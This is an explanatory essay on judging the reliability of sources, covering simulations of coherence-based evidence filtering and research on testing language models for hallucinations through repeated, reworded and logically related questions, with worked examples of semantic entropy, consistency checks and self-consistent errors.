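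A reader can guard against bias by judging a study's method before looking at its result. *Of preferences and priors* used such blinded ratings as a benchmark in its experiments, and found that both preferences and prior beliefs biased the judgments of partisans who knew the same study's result.

### Simulated agents who filter by coherence

Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, used a computer simulation to study when it helps to reject evidence that fits badly. Their agents try to learn the probabilities in a small world with four yes-or-no facts: whether it is cloudy, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on and whether the grass is wet. The agents know which facts influence which, but not how strongly. In each of 50 rounds they receive a batch of 100 observations. Ordinary agents update on every batch. Filtering agents first work out which overall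 state of the world they would consider most probable after updating, and they reject the whole batch if that state is less coherent than the one they considered most probable before.

The evidence can be noisy, with some observed values flipped at random, or biased, with some observations drawn from a false version of the world. As an example of bias, Trpin and Justin imagine a sprinkler company that plays down how often rain makes grass wet. The table shows how much closer to the truth the filtering agents ended up, where a minus sign means they ended up further away. The scale is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for an agent whose probabilities are all correct.

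| Evidence | Starting beliefs off by up to 5 points | Starting beliefs off by up to 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% noise | +0.59 | +0.12 |
| 5% noise | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 30% bias | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 5% bias | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Filtering helped most when the evidence was very noisy and the agent started with nearly correct beliefs. With biased evidence, it did not help on average at any setting, and it sometimes led agents to reject good evidence and keep bad evidence. This happened even though Trpin and Justin had made the biased picture less coherent than the true one.

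The benefit under noise may have little to do with coherence. At 30% noise, something that is true 90% of the time appears true only 66% of the time, no matter how many observations an agent makes. The ordinary agents took the observed frequencies to be the true ones, so their beliefs became less accurate. An agent with nearly correct beliefs who ignored all the evidence would also have avoided this. The study compared filtering agents only with agents who accept all evidence, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking coherence and how much came simply from resisting changes in belief.

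Justin and Trpin's *Coherentist Echo Chambers* describes a related simulation, in which groups of ten agents started with false beliefs and a source that was entirely misleading. The source's accuracy rose by one percentage point a round, and from round 100 it gave only accurate information. By round 300 the ordinary agents had learned the truth, but the filtering agents on average still had false beliefs. The misleading picture in this simulation was more coherent than the truth, and Justin and Trpin had not yet tested one that was less coherent than the truth.

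Justin and Trpin, in *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, call the method a "high-risk, high-reward strategy". They suggest that a scientific consensus is a sign of good starting beliefs, that poor studies tend to be noisy and that industry-funded ones tend to be biased. These signs help only if the hearer can recognize them, and someone in a biased community will probably see a consensus there too.

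### Grounds for believing a surprising claim

Independent agreement can outweigh a low prior, as it did with Anna and Ben. A second, equally reliable guest who said the same would raise the probability of boar in Greenland from 9% to 50%, and a third would raise it to 91%. The king of Siam could likewise have questioned several Dutch merchants separately.

A single source can be enough if the source was in a position to know and the hearer was not. The hearer should ask what she would have seen if the claim were true. If she would have seen just what she has seen, as with the prince and the ice, she has no evidence against the claim, and she may be right to believe a source with a good record on matters she can check. If the claim should have left traces that she would have noticed, their absence counts against it. Someone who tells her that boar roam the local park has to explain why she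 has seen no sign of them, which someone who says they roam Greenland does not.

She can also withhold belief while somebody checks the claim. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, with a statistical significance well above the usual threshold for a discovery. Other physicists doubted the result because it contradicted relativity, and investigators later found a faulty fibre-optic connection. Trpin and Justin contrast this with Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge, which was slightly off because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later experiments often gave better values, but scientists played down the ones that differed from his, and the correction took decades. They used Millikan's figure to decide which new measurements to trust, so the ones they accepted agreed with it and lost much of the independence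 that could have exposed his mistake.

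## Testing an AI by repeating and rewording the question

Repeating a question is a better test of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, than of a human witness. A witness remembers earlier answers and can repeat them, while a model can answer the same question a hundred times in separate conversations without access to its earlier answers. But the answers still come from one source, so an error in what the model has learned can appear in all of them.

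### Why the answers vary

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". The training text probably mentions Messi many times, so "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. The name John Smith could refer to many people, so many professions have similar chances of being picked.

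The model will usually name a profession anyway. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this tendency to training that rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so a model that gives "carpenter" 30% and "plumber" 29% will say "carpenter" every time. Getting the same answer ten times at this setting is therefore no more evidence that the answer is true than getting it once. Rewording the question can still change the answer, because the probabilities depend on the question's exact text.

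### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT was an early method for finding false statements by repetition. Its most accurate version has four steps:

1. Ask the question at temperature 0 and keep the answer.
2. Ask it 20 more times at temperature 1, each time separately.
3. For each sentence of the first answer, ask a language model whether each of the 20 other answers supports it.
4. Count 0 for every yes and 1 for every no, and take the average. A sentence with a high average is probably false.

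Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found something false in 73% of the sentences. The researchers then ranked the sentences by score. Averaged over every possible cutoff, about 93% of the sentences above the cutoff were false, compared with 73% for a random order. When they used the same scores to pick out true sentences, an average of 67% of those picked were true, compared with 27% for a random order. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

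A simpler use of repetition is to take the majority answer. This helps only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of 11 answers will be right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers 98% of the time. If the model answers correctly only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%.

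In practice, taking the majority of repeated answers can improve accuracy only slightly. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had models reason through each question five times, then compared the majority answer with a single answer given without reasoning. Among the models that could do this reliably, accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and some of that gain may have come from the reasoning.

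### Semantic entropy

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so a program that compares only the wording will see disagreement where there is none. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in the journal *Nature*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judged whether they did. The last step measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

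semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The semantic entropy is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten answers are Canberra, there is one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy | Share of the most common answer |
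|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 70% |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 | 10% |

The middle rows show that entropy and the majority share can rank splits differently. The 7–2–1 split has the higher entropy because it has three groups, but its leading answer has a larger share. Someone deciding whether to trust the leading answer should look at its share too.

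Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simply counting answers worked about as well. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.79, meaning a right answer had a 79% chance of scoring as more certain than a wrong one. Entropy based on exact wording had an AUC of 0.69. The models in that comparison, such as Llama 2, are also outdated now.

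Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only because one covers her family and the other her career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say it does not help when a model is consistently wrong because of errors in its training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* nevertheless calls semantic entropy readily usable as a safety gate in hospitals, alongside other safeguards. It could reasonably stop a doctor from relying on an answer that changes every time, but it would miss a medical misconception that the model learned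 from its training text.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on how the question is phrased. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They always took the model's most probable output, so that answers would not vary by chance. A language model wrote several rewordings of each question, and the researchers discarded those that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change of meaning.

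They then compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across all the wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differ:

| Model | SimpleQA (hard facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 16% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15% | 14% | 4% | 6% |
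| Qwen-3 1.7B | 22% | 23% | 11% | 12% |

The highest rate of changed results for any model was just above 23%, and most rates were well below that. Overall accuracy hides these changes because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right both in the original wording and by majority across wordings, although the result changed for 23% of them.

On the factual questions, the rates probably understate how often the answers changed. Faghih and colleagues classed each answer as right, wrong or not attempted, so two different wrong answers, such as Sydney under one wording and Melbourne under another, counted as consistent.

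Some models also got many questions wrong at first but right in at least one other wording. Faghih and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it. They argue that luck is an unlikely explanation, since a question about a capital has thousands of possible wrong answers. But often only a few answers are plausible. If a model picked at random from Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne for each of nine wordings, it would pick Canberra at least once 97% of the time. A user who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which of the nine answers to believe.

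Faghih and colleagues also told models to reword the question before answering. They report an improvement in six of seven models, meaning that the share of right answers rose. But in five of the seven, the share of wrong answers rose far more, because the models declined fewer questions. For example, Qwen-3 8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3%.

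### Changing the context

Another test keeps the question's wording the same but puts an irrelevant sentence before it. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) gives the example of asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 after remarking that artists can release an EP in any year of their career. The added sentence must be on the same topic, favour no answer and do more than restate the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how far the two sets differed. A smaller difference gives a higher consistency score.

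They compared this test with repeating the question, rewording it and asking the model how confident it was. The table gives the AUC of each method as a predictor of correct answers, averaged over 16 models:

| Task | Repeating | Rewording | Changed context | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| School arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
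| High school statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Biographies | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Writing code | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Hard facts | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Changing the context did best on every task, but this was Wu, Jiang and Aragam's own method, and it beat plain repetition by less than 0.04 on four of the six tasks. Rewording did slightly worse than repetition throughout, which they attribute partly to rewordings that changed the meaning. All three methods did much better than asking the model how confident it was, which was hardly better than chance.

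The score is also incomplete because it measures only whether the extra sentence changes the spread of answers, not how wide that spread is. A model that said yes half the time and no the other half, with or without the sentence, would in principle get a perfect score. Anyone who uses this test should also check how much the answers vary within each set.

### Where consistency predicted little

None of the methods was much use on the statistics questions. For five of the 16 models, rewording had an AUC below 0.5, so a right answer was more likely than not to score as less consistent than a wrong one. Wu and colleagues, who warn that "a model can be consistent and still wrong", found a cluster of statistics questions on which models kept giving the same wrong answers.

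Lunardi and colleagues found that more consistent models can even be less accurate. They gave 34 models multiple-choice questions in the original wording and five rewordings. On average, a model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions in each set. Consistency correlated positively with accuracy among the larger models (0.79) but negatively among the smaller ones (−0.51).

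The scores of the weakest models suggest one reason. Four of them had identical accuracy on all six sets of questions, between 22% and 27%, about what random guessing among four options would give. They probably all picked the same option number every time. A model that always answers "1" is perfectly consistent under any rewording, but shuffling the options would expose it. These correlations also compare models with each other, so they don't show whether one model's consistent answers are more often right than its inconsistent ones.

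Consistency under rewording may not even show that a statement was in a model's training text. *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, a 2025 paper, compared the probabilities that models gave to the answer options under different wordings of a question. The average correlation between wordings was below 0.2 for every model but one, and it was no higher for sentences from the models' training text than for sentences outside it.

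### Guesses and learned errors

Repeating a question can expose guessing, and rewording it or changing the context can expose an answer that depends on the surrounding text. None of these tests can expose a false claim that the model has learned firmly. If a model's training text repeated often enough that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model might say so every time, whatever the wording. A wrong answer that a source repeats whenever asked is called a self-consistent error. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* likewise notes that explanations can have low entropy and still be invalid.

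How much a consistent answer is worth therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model is right about 70% of the questions in some field, and an answer passes if at least nine of ten samples agree with it. Suppose also that 90% of right answers pass, as do 90% of learned errors but only 5% of guesses. (These figures are invented.)

| Share of wrong answers that are learned errors | Wrong answers that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability that a passing answer is right |
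|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18 | 98% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 6.7 | 94% |
| 40% | 39% | 2.3 | 84% |
| 100% | 90% | 1 | 70% |

A user rarely knows which row of the table applies to her. Sampling a hundred answers instead of ten would separate guesses from firm answers more clearly, but it wouldn't change which row applies. The share of self-consistent errors may also change as models grow, so a pass rate measured on an old model may not apply to a new one.

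### Ways the test goes wrong

A rewording can change a question's meaning while keeping nearly all its words. "Who beat Germany in the final?" and "Who did Germany beat in the final?" have different correct answers, so a program that counted different answers as inconsistent would penalize a model for being right. Human annotators agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic checks on 92% to 98% of the pairs they judged. Even if only 7.6% of rewordings changed the meaning, independently of one another, 47% of sets of eight would contain at least one that did.

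The mismatch rate compares the original answer with the majority answer, which reduces the effect of a single bad rewording but doesn't eliminate it. When the researchers kept only the maths rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, GPT-4.1 Mini's mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to about 1.4%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%. If a model is already very consistent, bad rewordings may account for much of the inconsistency that remains.

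Leading questions can push all the answers the same way. Someone who asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize may get the same year ten times, although he won only one prize. A faithful rewording won't help, because it keeps the false assumption. An added sentence can also lead the model towards an answer or away from it. Wu and colleagues checked for this by counting right answers with and without the added sentences, and found no consistent change across 26 models. They acknowledge that some sentences could still have raised accuracy while others lowered it.

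Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong too. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. These answers were compatible, but the program put them in separate groups and flagged a confabulation. Whoever sets up the test has to decide how precise the answers need to be.

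The easiest mistake for an ordinary user to make is repeating the question in the same conversation. The model's input then includes its first answer, so the second answer isn't independent of the first. If the first answer was Sydney, the model may say Sydney again because the word is already in the conversation, or it may switch because the repeated question looks like a sign of doubt. The user should start a new conversation for each repetition and turn off any feature that carries information over from earlier ones.

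## Testing an AI by the logical relations between its answers

A model that has firmly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer every time someone asks. But it may also answer that the Australian parliament sits in the capital, and that it sits in Canberra. These three answers can't all be true, and a user can see this without knowing which city is the capital. The same method works for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as who will win an election, because the probabilities of related events constrain one another.

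### Questions that limit each other's answers

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this method for tasks where nobody can mark a model's answers because the model may be better than people. The tester finds questions whose correct answers must have a certain logical relation to each other, asks the model each question separately, and checks whether its answers have that relation. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong.

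The table gives the main relations that researchers use. Let A be the claim that a new bridge opens by 2030, and B the claim that the old ferry closes by then. (The forecasts are invented.)

| Relation | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 50% that the bridge opens by 2030, 60% that it doesn't |
| Consequence | If A implies C, P(A) is at most P(C) | 50% that it opens by 2030, 40% that it opens by 2032 |
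| "And" | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B) | 50% that it opens, 60% that it opens and the ferry closes |
| "Or" | P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B) | 50% that it opens, 20% that the ferry closes, 80% that at least one happens |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% that it opens, 60% that the ferry closes if it does, 40% that both happen |
| Order over time | A running total can't fall | 8,000 people will have climbed Everest by 2030, and 7,500 by 2035 |

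Similar checks exist for settled facts. The test suite in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) covers negation, implication and mutually exclusive claims, using statements such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog".

A violation doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the first row, the probabilities add up to 110%, so the two errors must total at least 10 percentage points, and at least one forecast must be off by 5 points or more. The 50% could be right and the 60% too high, or the other way round. Both could also be badly wrong, for example if the bridge has no funding yet.

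The tester can also get the logical relation between two questions wrong. "Will the Democrat win?" and "Will the Republican win?" aren't negations of each other if a third candidate is running. Probabilities of 60% and 60% would still be inconsistent, because they can't both win, but 45% and 45% would be consistent.

### Turning a violation into a certain loss

Incoherent probabilities expose a forecaster to bets that lose money whatever happens, as with the commentator and the minister. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this to measure how incoherent a model is. They asked models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one case a model gave these probabilities:

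- 40.00% that the stock would fall by at most one standard deviation
- 38.33% that it would stay level or rise by less than one
- 81.67% that one of these two things would happen

The model's probabilities for a small rise and a small fall in the stock should add up to its probability for a small move in either direction, which is 81.67%, but they add up to 78.33%. Suppose the model had to trade tickets that pay $100 if an outcome happens, at prices that match its probabilities. You could buy tickets on the small rise and the small fall for $78.33 in total, and sell the model a ticket on a small move in either direction for $81.67. You would keep the $3.34 difference whatever the stock did. If it made a small move, one of your tickets would pay the $100 you owed on the ticket you sold, and if it made a large move, no ticket would pay.

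Andrews and Sarkar divide this profit by the total face value of the tickets, here $300, which gives 1.1%. For each set of forecasts, a computer finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit on this scale. The result is also the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. Here, raising the first two probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by 1.1 is enough.

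### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Even a beginner can tell that some pairs of positions deserve the same rating. If there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, for example, rotating the board changes nothing. A position is also worth the same before and after a player makes the only legal move. The table shows how often Leela's two ratings differed:

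| Change to the position | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Serious failures were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force checkmate.

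Random testing also missed many of the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many when they used a search method that kept altering positions to make the two ratings differ more.

Fluri and colleagues conclude that a stronger chess program isn't necessarily more consistent. Leela did become more consistent when it searched further ahead, but eight times as much searching reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The conclusion rests on a comparison with Stockfish, another very strong program, and they warn that the two programs' rating differences aren't directly comparable. The evidence that a stronger program can be less consistent is therefore thin, but it is much clearer that a program can beat every human and still make moves that a beginner can prove are mistakes.

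The second test was forecasting. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 questions about events that were still years away, and counted a violation as strong if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 53% | 11% |
| Order over time | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

The last row compares P(A given B) × P(B) with P(B given A) × P(A), which should be equal. GPT-4 scores much worse on this than on negation, partly because the two tests are scored differently. A negation violation counts as strong if the sum of the two probabilities differs from 100% by more than 20 points. The Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 points counts as strong. It is fairer to compare the models within a row. GPT-4 improved greatly on negation but only slightly on Bayes'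 rule.

In the third test, which used legal decisions, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. They also tested a model that predicts human rights rulings. Rewording the fact it relied on most reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

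### Scoring forecasters before the outcome is known

If inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate, a consistency test could show today which forecaster to trust about 2035. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions whose answers were known but which the models hadn't seen in training. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles. GPT-4o then turned these into sets of related questions for ten checks. They had a model rank possible combinations by relevance, to avoid questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows, and they discarded sets whose questions didn't have the intended relation.

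Their arbitrage score also measures a guaranteed profit, but the betting works differently. A bettor replaces each of the forecaster's probabilities with her own. For each question, she receives the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to it. The score is the largest total she can be sure of. For a claim and its negation, it is:

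score = −2 ln(√(P(A) × (1 − P(not-A))) + √((1 − P(A)) × P(not-A)))

Suppose the forecaster gives the bridge a 50% chance of opening and a 60% chance of not opening. The bettor does best with 44.9% and 55.1%. If the bridge opens, she loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, she gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. Her net gain is about 0.01 either way, and Paleka and colleagues count a gain of 0.01 or more as a failure by the forecaster. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points, but they give her a gain of 0.057 because 1% is so close to zero. By this standard o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the question sets from forecasting sites.

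Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate:

| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
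|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not-A and B) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy very well. The negation check is the easiest to set up, but on the news questions the forecasters who did better on it were, if anything, less accurate. There were also few forecasters, and better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the combined arbitrage score predicted accuracy only slightly better than a test that involved no forecasting. A second way of scoring violations, based on sampling error, had higher correlations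 of 0.85 and 0.66.

Andrews and Sarkar found an even stronger relationship in 15 models, including several from 2026, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and the Brier score. But accuracy varied only a little, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, even though the guaranteed profit used to measure incoherence varied a hundredfold, from 0.2% to 20%.

### How the tester asks

The same model can look coherent or incoherent depending on how the tester asks. Andrews and Sarkar normally asked each of 14 related questions in a separate session. When they put all 14 to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. A model that sees all the questions can make its answers consistent, just as a witness can fit later claims to earlier ones. This may help explain why most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two scores that measured consistency between the probabilities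 they gave to different outcomes of the same event.

GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less coherent when the user made an irrelevant remark about having had coffee that morning or a phone battery being at 70%. Some remarks increased its incoherence about tenfold.

The result also depends on which number is counted as the model's answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 100%. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote down its probabilities, the total was off by 12 points on average. When Li and colleagues instead used the probability the model gave to "yes" as its next word, the total was off by 29 points. Measured that way, the model leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs, whereas its written probabilities leaned towards "yes". For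 Jev, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, the total was off by only 6 points. But when Jev gave probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied to each text, they added up to 114% on average. A model can therefore do fairly well on negation and worse when there are more than two possibilities.

Averages can hide violations too. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, studied simulated discussions in which a model sees a claim, its own earlier probability and its neighbours' probabilities, and then gives a new probability. They replaced the claim with its opposite and changed every probability to match, so that 70% became 30%. The model's answers to the original and reversed versions should add up to 100%, which Imel and Qi call complement consistency. On 2,304 situations from a simulation, the answers of Qwen3-4B added up to 118% on average.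 On a set of false claims from real fact-checks, the average was 102%, but the individual sums missed 100% by 29 points on average, some too high and some too low.

In a controlled test of three small models, the inconsistency was two to ten times as large as the change caused by rewording that kept the same meaning, so these failures weren't just a general sensitivity to wording. Larger models may do much better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

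### Making forecasts consistent

Removing a known inconsistency is easy but doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 11% to 3%, but the model did no better on Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions and replaces GPT-4o-mini's probabilities with the consistent ones a bettor would choose. It became more consistent on the checks used to correct it. It didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate, though they tested only a few versions.

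Correcting inconsistent answers by averaging them can bring only a small gain in accuracy. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 50%, but its answer to the opposite question implies 40%, so the average is 45%. If the two answers differ by d, the squared error of their average is lower than the mean of their squared errors by exactly d²/4. Here d is 0.1, so the improvement is 0.0025, whether or not the claim is true. One of the original answers is still closer to the truth than the average, but the inconsistency alone isn't enough to identify which. When Imel and Qi fed averaged answers back into their simulations, the final forecasts were more accurate than those from the better of the two original wordings for only one of three models.

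Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got a larger improvement by training a model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling them. They compared it with other ways of correcting a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of negation and similar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
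| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Replacement with the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

Two methods removed every violation, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps because it can show which of two conflicting forecasts had better evidence. The training also rewarded accuracy on past questions, so the improvement didn't come from consistency alone.

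### Trusting a single answer

These correlations, like those in the rewording tests, compare whole models, so they don't show whether to trust a single answer. Suppose a strong forecaster passes 90% of consistency checks and is right about 80% of events, while a weak one passes 50% and is right about 60%. Suppose also that each forecaster is as accurate on the answers that fail a check as on those that pass. Someone who knows she is using the strong forecaster then learns nothing from a pass about whether the answer is right. If she doesn't know which one she has and thinks each equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the answer is right from 70% to 73%, because it is some evidence that she has the strong one.

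A forecaster can also pass most of the checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who always says 50% passes several, including negation, and by their formulas this forecaster would pass seven of the ten. It would fail the two conditional checks, since 50% of 50% is 25%, and the one that splits "A or B" into two separate parts. On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy.

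A model can look consistent because it is almost certain of every answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used questions that take two steps, such as when the director of a certain film died. A model should be at least as confident in its answer when told who the director was as when it has to work that out. They first measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, and the model broke this rule on 31% of questions. When they asked the model to judge its own answers instead, the rate fell to 4.9%, but only because it was almost certain of nearly everything. Those judgments were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

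Someone who uses only base rates can pass every check. Suppose it rains on 30% of April days in a town, and a forecaster takes every probability from the town's weather records, including how often it rains two days in a row. The forecasts are coherent because they all come from the same records. They are also right on average, with a Brier score of 0.21, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But the forecaster gives every day in April the same 30% chance of rain, so the forecasts can't help a couple choose an April date for an outdoor wedding.

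## How consistency tests fare as AI sources improve

Repeating a question can expose a model's guesses but not its firmly learned errors. A stronger model may guess less, so that most of its remaining errors are firmly learned ones. The test would then catch a smaller share of the model's errors.

### The same test on a weaker and a stronger model

Suppose a weaker model is right 80% of the time, and an answer passes if the model gives it nearly every time someone asks. 95% of its right answers pass, and so do 20% of its wrong ones. A stronger model is right 95% of the time, and its pass rates are 99% and 80%. (Both models are invented.) The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers from each:

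| Model | Right, pass | Wrong, pass | Right, fail | Wrong, fail | Probability right after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 7,600 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 95% | 20% |
| Stronger | 9,405 | 400 | 95 | 100 | 96% | 49% |

The consistency test catches four out of five of the weaker model's errors but only one out of five of the stronger model's. A pass raises the probability that the weaker model is right from 80% to 95%, but for the stronger model it only raises it from 95% to about 96%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 4.75 for the weaker model and 1.24 for the stronger one.

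A failed consistency test is slightly better evidence of an error for the stronger model (likelihood ratio 1/20) than for the weaker one (1/16). The stronger model's failing answers are still right about half the time, but only because 95% of all its answers are right. About one in 50 of its answers fails, so a user could check all the failures by hand.

With both models, 400 of every 10,000 answers are errors that pass the consistency test. These make up 20% of the weaker model's errors but 80% of the stronger model's, because the stronger model makes far fewer errors that fail the test. For someone who accepts every answer, switching to the stronger model cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%. For someone who already accepts only answers that pass, switching cuts the error rate only from 5% to 4%, though it raises the share of answers she can use from 80% to 98%.

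### Counting self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in nine open models, five from the Qwen2.5 series and four from the Llama 3 series. The models ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions came from a science collection (SciQ) and a trivia collection (TriviaQA).

For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing. As the models got larger, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of all errors, as in the invented example.
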